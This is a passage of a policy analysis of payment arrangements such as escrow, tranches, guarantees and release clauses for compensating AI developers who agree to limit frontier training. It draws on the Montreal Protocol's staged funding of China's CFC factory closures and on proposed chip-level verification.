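Colombia's coca farmers uprooted their crops first, and when the government failed to pay them, they had no fund to draw on. Payment in advance would have protected the farmers but not the government. A deposit with a bank would have partly protected both sides, but the government would have had to find the money earlier.

### One deal under three payment schedules

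Suppose a developer agrees to eight quarters of restraint. Each quarter costs it $100 million, and the payer promises $120 million in return. If both sides keep the agreement, the developer gives up $800 million and receives $960 million, for a net gain of $160 million. The calculations below leave out interest, restart costs and any competitive advantage lost to rivals, and assume that each side notices immediately if the other defaults.

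If the payer hands over all $960 million on signing, it can't default, but it loses the full amount if the developer keeps the money and resumes the work it agreed to stop. If no court can order a refund, paying everything upfront is reasonable only when the developer gives up something it can't quickly replace.

Payment after each quarter moves the risk to the developer. The developer is most exposed at the end of the first quarter, when it has lost $100 million of business and received nothing. If the payer misses the eighth payment, the developer is still $40 million ahead because of the seven earlier payments. The payer loses no money if the developer openly resumes, because it pays only for quarters of restraint it has already received. But a payer that needed two full years may still be disappointed if the developer resumes in the eighth quarter, having already collected $840 million.

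The third arrangement adds an *escrow*, meaning money or assets that a third party holds and releases under agreed rules. Before the restraint begins, the payer deposits $240 million with a bank, enough for two quarters. The payer then pays every quarter as before, and the bank covers any missed payment. If nothing goes wrong, the deposit pays for the last two quarters, so the total price is still $960 million. A developer that stops complying once the account is empty loses nothing. If the developer breaks the restraint before then, the bank returns what is left of the deposit to the payer.

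| Payment schedule | Developer's largest loss | Payer's largest loss | Payer's money needed on signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in advance | None | $960 million | $960 million |
| After each quarter | $100 million | None | None |
| After each quarter, with two quarters in escrow | None | None, or $240 million if the bank pays despite a breach | $240 million |

The exception in the last row matters when the two sides disagree about the facts. Suppose the payer accuses the developer of secret training and stops paying. If the bank covers every missed payment, a developer that has cheated can collect $240 million. If the bank waits for a ruling, an honest developer loses $100 million for each quarter it holds back. One compromise is for the bank to pay unless an independent inspector certifies a breach within 30 days.

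Escrow is fairly cheap. If the payer borrows at 8 per cent a year and the account earns 4 per cent, the deposit costs the payer about $19 million over two years, or 2 per cent of the price.

The deposit also solves a problem at the end of the deal. Without a court, the payer has no reason to pay for the eighth quarter once that quarter is over. The developer, expecting this, has no reason to hold back in the eighth quarter, so the payer has no reason to pay for the seventh, and so on back to the start. Cash payments fail in much the same way in Stafford and Trager's model. With a deposit, each payment in effect buys a later quarter of restraint. Suppose a quarter is worth $150 million to the payer, and it skips the payment for the sixth. The bank pays from the deposit instead, which leaves enough for the seventh quarter but not the eighth. The payer has saved $120 million but lost restraint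 worth $150 million, so it does better to pay. A deposit of one quarter's payment would create this incentive. The second quarter's payment gives the two sides time to sort out a late payment before the developer stops holding back.

### Terms that deal with a missed payment

A *tranche* is one instalment of compensation, released when a stated condition is met, such as a quarter without forbidden training. Smaller tranches reduce the amount at risk. Monthly payments of $40 million would cut the developer's largest loss to about $33 million without escrow. But they would require 24 inspections instead of eight, and each inspection would give the payer another chance to claim that the developer had not met the condition. The parties can reduce this risk by naming in the contract an inspector that neither side employs, and by agreeing to treat the condition as met if no report arrives by a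 set date.

A guarantee from a bank or another government can replace the deposit. Under a standby letter of credit, a bank must pay when the developer presents the documents listed in the letter, and the payer can't normally prevent this by alleging a breach of the main contract. The payer keeps the use of its money but pays a fee. At 1.5 per cent a year, a $240 million guarantee would cost $3.6 million a year, compared with nearly $10 million for the escrow. However, the developer then depends on the guarantor. If the payer is a powerful government, it may be able to stop a bank under its jurisdiction from paying.

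Interest on arrears compensates the developer for waiting. A developer with a quarterly discount factor of 0.95 needs about $6.3 million in interest on a $120 million payment that arrives a quarter late. Interest also removes the payer's gain from delay if the rate is at least as high as the payer's borrowing rate. It does little to deter a payer that never intends to settle the debt, and a very high rate can make the arrears grow until the payer is better off abandoning the deal.

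A notice period requires the developer to announce that a payment is missing and give the payer time to send it. A 30-day period would expose the developer to another $33 million of lost business, and the payer could use it as an interest-free loan every quarter unless the contract limited how often it could do so. The period also has to allow for how late the payer tends to pay. North Korea's fuel oil for 1998 arrived about four months late, a delay the country chose to tolerate. A 30-day limit would have freed North Korea to restart plutonium production, while a six-month limit would have kept the production freeze in place.

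Proportionate suspension lets the developer relax the restraint in line with the shortfall. This suits limits that can vary by degree, such as the number of chips assigned to frontier research. It works badly for a cap on training runs, because the developer either trains a forbidden model or doesn't, and it permanently keeps any model it trains. For such a cap, the contract could let the developer prepare in stages, rehiring staff after one missed payment, renting computing power after two, and starting training only after three. Each stage would lower the cost of restarting and make the threat to resume more credible, but it would also leave the developer closer to a dangerous model if the payer then caught up.

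An automatic release clause ends the restraint on a fixed date after a missed payment, without a court ruling. The developer then doesn't have to guess whether the default is serious enough to end the restraint, which is often unclear under contract law. But a clerical error or a disputed inspection could end a restraint that both sides still want. A contract can guard against this by requiring a final warning to a named official.

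### How the ozone treaty paid for factory closures

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-damaging chemicals, has the strongest record of paying in stages for verified closure. Richer members finance its Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. Governments set up the fund in 1990 and replenish it every three years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

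In March 1999 the Fund's executive committee agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to close all its factories that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and aerosols. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) records that the committee approved the first two tranches that year, totaling $21.8 million. In November the committee also approved a similar agreement with India for $82 million.

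The World Bank, which managed the Chinese programme, first financed companies one at a time (World Bank 2014). This was slow and costly, and it gave no control over the national total. The Bank then switched to financing whole industries. Companies bid for contracts, which went to those with the lowest cost per kilogram, and payment depended on performance. Inspectors certified that companies had dismantled their old equipment. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* (Zhao 2002) found that paying by industry closed major loopholes and was far more effective than paying by project. An AI agreement that compensated a single laboratory would leave a similar loophole, because its staff could move to an unrestrained competitor.

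According to the Bank, China closed its last six CFC factories on July 1, 2007, two and a half years early. In 2010 the committee made a small exception, allowing China and India to make medical-grade CFCs for export to inhaler manufacturers, subject to audits and a possible penalty for excess production. From 1997 to 2013 the Fund gave $440 million to the whole Chinese programme, which also covered several other chemicals.

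The Multilateral Fund's later *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee* shows the terms in detail. It sets out $270 million in funding for 2011 to 2015 and covers hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to the ozone layer. To receive a tranche, China must have met its national limits in every year so far, normally with independent verification. It must also submit checks on a random sample of at least 5 per cent of the production lines converted that year. If it misses a target, it loses its right to the scheduled money. The committee may resume funding once China has caught up, and may deduct a set amount for each kilogram of the shortfall.

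Even so, the Fund scheduled 59 per cent of the money for 2011 and 2012, before the first annual limit took effect in 2013. Factories have to buy new equipment before they can stop using the old gas, so some payment in advance was probably unavoidable. The terms protect the Fund much better than they protect China. The Fund promises the money only "in principle", and the agreement gives China no right to charge interest or suspend its limits if a tranche is late.

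The Fund's donors also paid late. In November 1999 they owed $124 million for the years 1991 to 1998, about an eighth of what they had pledged. The late payments probably did little immediate harm because the World Bank and the other agencies that ran the projects received funds well before they spent them. By the end of 1998 the agencies had spent only about half of what the committee had approved, and the unspent money worked rather like an escrow.

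Recipients caused delays too. UNEP reported that at three meetings in 2009 and 2010, countries and agencies had submitted only about half of the tranche requests on time. The committee applied its penalty clause in one case during that period. By the end of 2009, projects that the Fund had financed worldwide had eliminated about 446,000 of a planned 457,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do.

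### The return of a banned gas

The closures in China did not prevent later violations. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports that scientists noticed levels of CFC-11 had been falling more slowly than expected since 2013. In 2018 they estimated the unexplained emissions at about 13,000 tonnes a year, and researchers later traced more than half to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, bought samples from Chinese suppliers and found foam makers using the gas. The agency suggested that the phase-out of an HCFC had raised the price of legal alternatives and made the banned gas attractive again.

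Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies in the autumn of 2018. They found CFC-11 in products from ten companies and discovered two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. That is a tiny fraction of the estimated emissions, so the inspectors either missed most of the producers or arrived after production had stopped. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, which suggests that the crackdown worked.

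The treaty's members imposed no formal penalty, but China had a financial reason to cooperate. In 2013 the Fund had promised China up to $385 million to end HCFC production, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. In 2018 Japan warned that it might be difficult to maintain its level of support for the Fund if illegal production continued. UNEP's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* records that China committed to report on its enforcement at two later meetings and to consider commissioning an outside study of what had gone wrong. A payer that expects to make more payments can thus keep some influence after paying for a particular closure.

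### What the ozone treaty had that AI lacks

A CFC factory's owner could switch to making another gas, and the Fund only had to cover the extra cost. A developer that gives up frontier training has no comparable substitute to sell, so compensation has to replace much more of its income. The countries that paid had stopped making CFCs for most uses by the mid-1990s, years before they asked China to close its factories. By contrast, a leading AI developer that pays a trailing rival may continue its own research and widen its lead.

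Verifying the CFC phase-out was also easier than verifying limits on AI would be. Inspectors can watch workers dismantle a chemical reactor, but AI chips have many permitted uses. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so stations far from China could detect it, although scientists took about five years to raise the alarm. A secret training run releases nothing that a distant station could measure.

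China had reasons to comply besides the money. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, cite China's wish to appear responsible and its environmental agency's interest in gaining authority. A government might also value a reputation for restraint in AI, but its technology and defence ministries would often gain more from a larger AI programme.

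### Devices specific to AI

A payer can already provide access to models or rented chips in stages. The restrained developer might receive a larger allocation after each quarter in which its compliance is verified. The payer could cut off access if the developer cheated, but could do so just as quickly if the developer was honest. A second provider in a neutral country could agree to supply the same capacity if the payer stopped, which would be a guarantee in computing power instead of money.

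Chips could also serve as security. Patell and Guest discuss escrow as a way for the United States to back a promise not to use powerful AI to endanger other countries' survival. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, keep using them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke the promise. Because the chips would remain useful, unlike cash in escrow, the arrangement could continue indefinitely. A leader could back a compensation promise in the same way. If it failed to pay, the host country would hand the chips to the laggard.

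Patell and Guest call such mechanisms speculative and describe several difficulties. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, its owner can wait until then and break the promise afterwards. The right amount is also hard to choose, since rapid growth would erode a deposit as it would any fixed penalty. They suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A state with very powerful AI might also take its deposit back by force. Chips deposited to back a compensation promise would also soon become outdated, so the leader would have to keep replacing them.

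Shared ownership is already common in the industry, as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI shows. In the example above, the leader could pay with shares worth $960 million, transferring an eighth of them after each verified quarter. If the leader pulled ahead, its shares would probably rise, so the laggard would gain something from the lead it feared. The laggard would also damage its own investment by racing. But the shares could fall even if the leader never defaulted, and a minority owner usually can't make a company pay dividends. An arrangement between competitors would also face merger law and the legal objections to paying a rival to hold back.

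The most ambitious proposals would build limits into AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an additional processor, inside a tamper-resistant casing, that could verify what a chip had done and block certain uses. Makers of commercial security processors did not design them to withstand attacks by states. Rival governments would need to agree on a design, oversee the factories and keep a register of chips. Testers might examine one in every thousand finished devices, giving them a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could build its own security processor into every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed.

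Such chips could carry an operating licence that expired each quarter. The payer could then deliver all the chips at the start, and the licence would lapse if the developer broke the restraint. But whoever controlled the licence could also default by refusing to renew it. Aarne and Petrie warn that flaws in a licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. If the chips were compensation, a neutral body would therefore have to issue the renewals. Like inspections, the mechanism would miss work on better algorithms that used only a few unregistered chips.

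| Device | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Rented chips and models that a provider can cut off | A neutral backup supplier |
| Chips as security | Data centres abroad that companies use remotely | Forfeiture after a broken promise |
| Shared ownership | Minority stakes in AI developers | Shares released after verified restraint |
| Chip-level guarantees | Commercial security processors | Chips that rival states trust to verify and limit AI training |

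### Should the restraint depend on payment?

Automatic release protects the developer, but it may endanger people who had no part in the contract. If the restraint prevents dangerous training, a payment dispute could allow the developer to resume it. Payment can also be late without bad faith. The American government shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, so a payment that needed a new budget vote could have missed a 30-day grace period even if most legislators supported it. Under a similar clause, China might have been entitled to keep making CFCs in 1999 because other countries were behind with their contributions.

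This objection doesn't apply to every restraint. Microsoft's old limits were commercial, so ending them over a default would have endangered nobody. The more harm a developer could do to others by resuming the restrained work, the stronger the case for keeping the restraint in force even without payment.

A legislature could instead forbid training above a threshold and promise the affected developers a fixed sum as a separate debt. If the government failed to pay, the developers could sue, as American health insurers did over unpaid subsidies, but they would have to obey the limit in the meantime.

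Without such a promise, American developers could expect little compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. That would normally cover a seizure of chips, since the Supreme Court applied the rule to movable property in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015). But when the government only limits how owners use their property, courts usually apply the test from Penn Central v. New York City (1978), weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action. Developers could still sell existing models and use their chips for other work, which would weaken their claim.

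Two Supreme Court cases involved restrictions similar to an AI pause. In United States v. Central Eureka Mining (1958), the Court denied compensation to gold-mine owners whom the government had ordered to stop work during the Second World War. In Tahoe-Sierra (2002), it held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. Congress could therefore probably limit AI training temporarily without compensating anyone, and developers would depend on whatever compensation it chose to promise.

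The main objection to making compensation a separate debt is that developers and states will not accept it without security. A company can't veto a law, but it can lobby against it or move its research abroad, and a state can refuse to sign a treaty. They have good reason to be cautious, because the payer loses its strongest motive for paying if they must keep to the restraint whether or not it pays.

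In the example, a developer with two quarters' payments in escrow and a right to stop loses nothing. If it must hold back for all eight quarters and the payer defaults from the start, it gives up $800 million and receives only the $240 million deposit, a loss of $560 million. It would need a deposit of $800 million to break even. A guarantee of the full $960 million would cost the payer less, about $14 million in the first year at a fee of 1.5 per cent, and the cost would fall as the payer made its payments. A government could also set aside the whole sum by law at the start, which would avoid later budget votes.

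The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise between releasing a party automatically when support fails to arrive and binding it regardless. Under Article 5, a developing country that has taken all practicable steps but can't comply because promised finance or technology has not arrived may notify the treaty's secretariat. The members then decide what to do, and until they meet, nobody may start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country. An AI agreement could refer missed payments to a similar body, which could pay the developer from a reserve fund or relax less important limits while keeping the ban on the most dangerous training.
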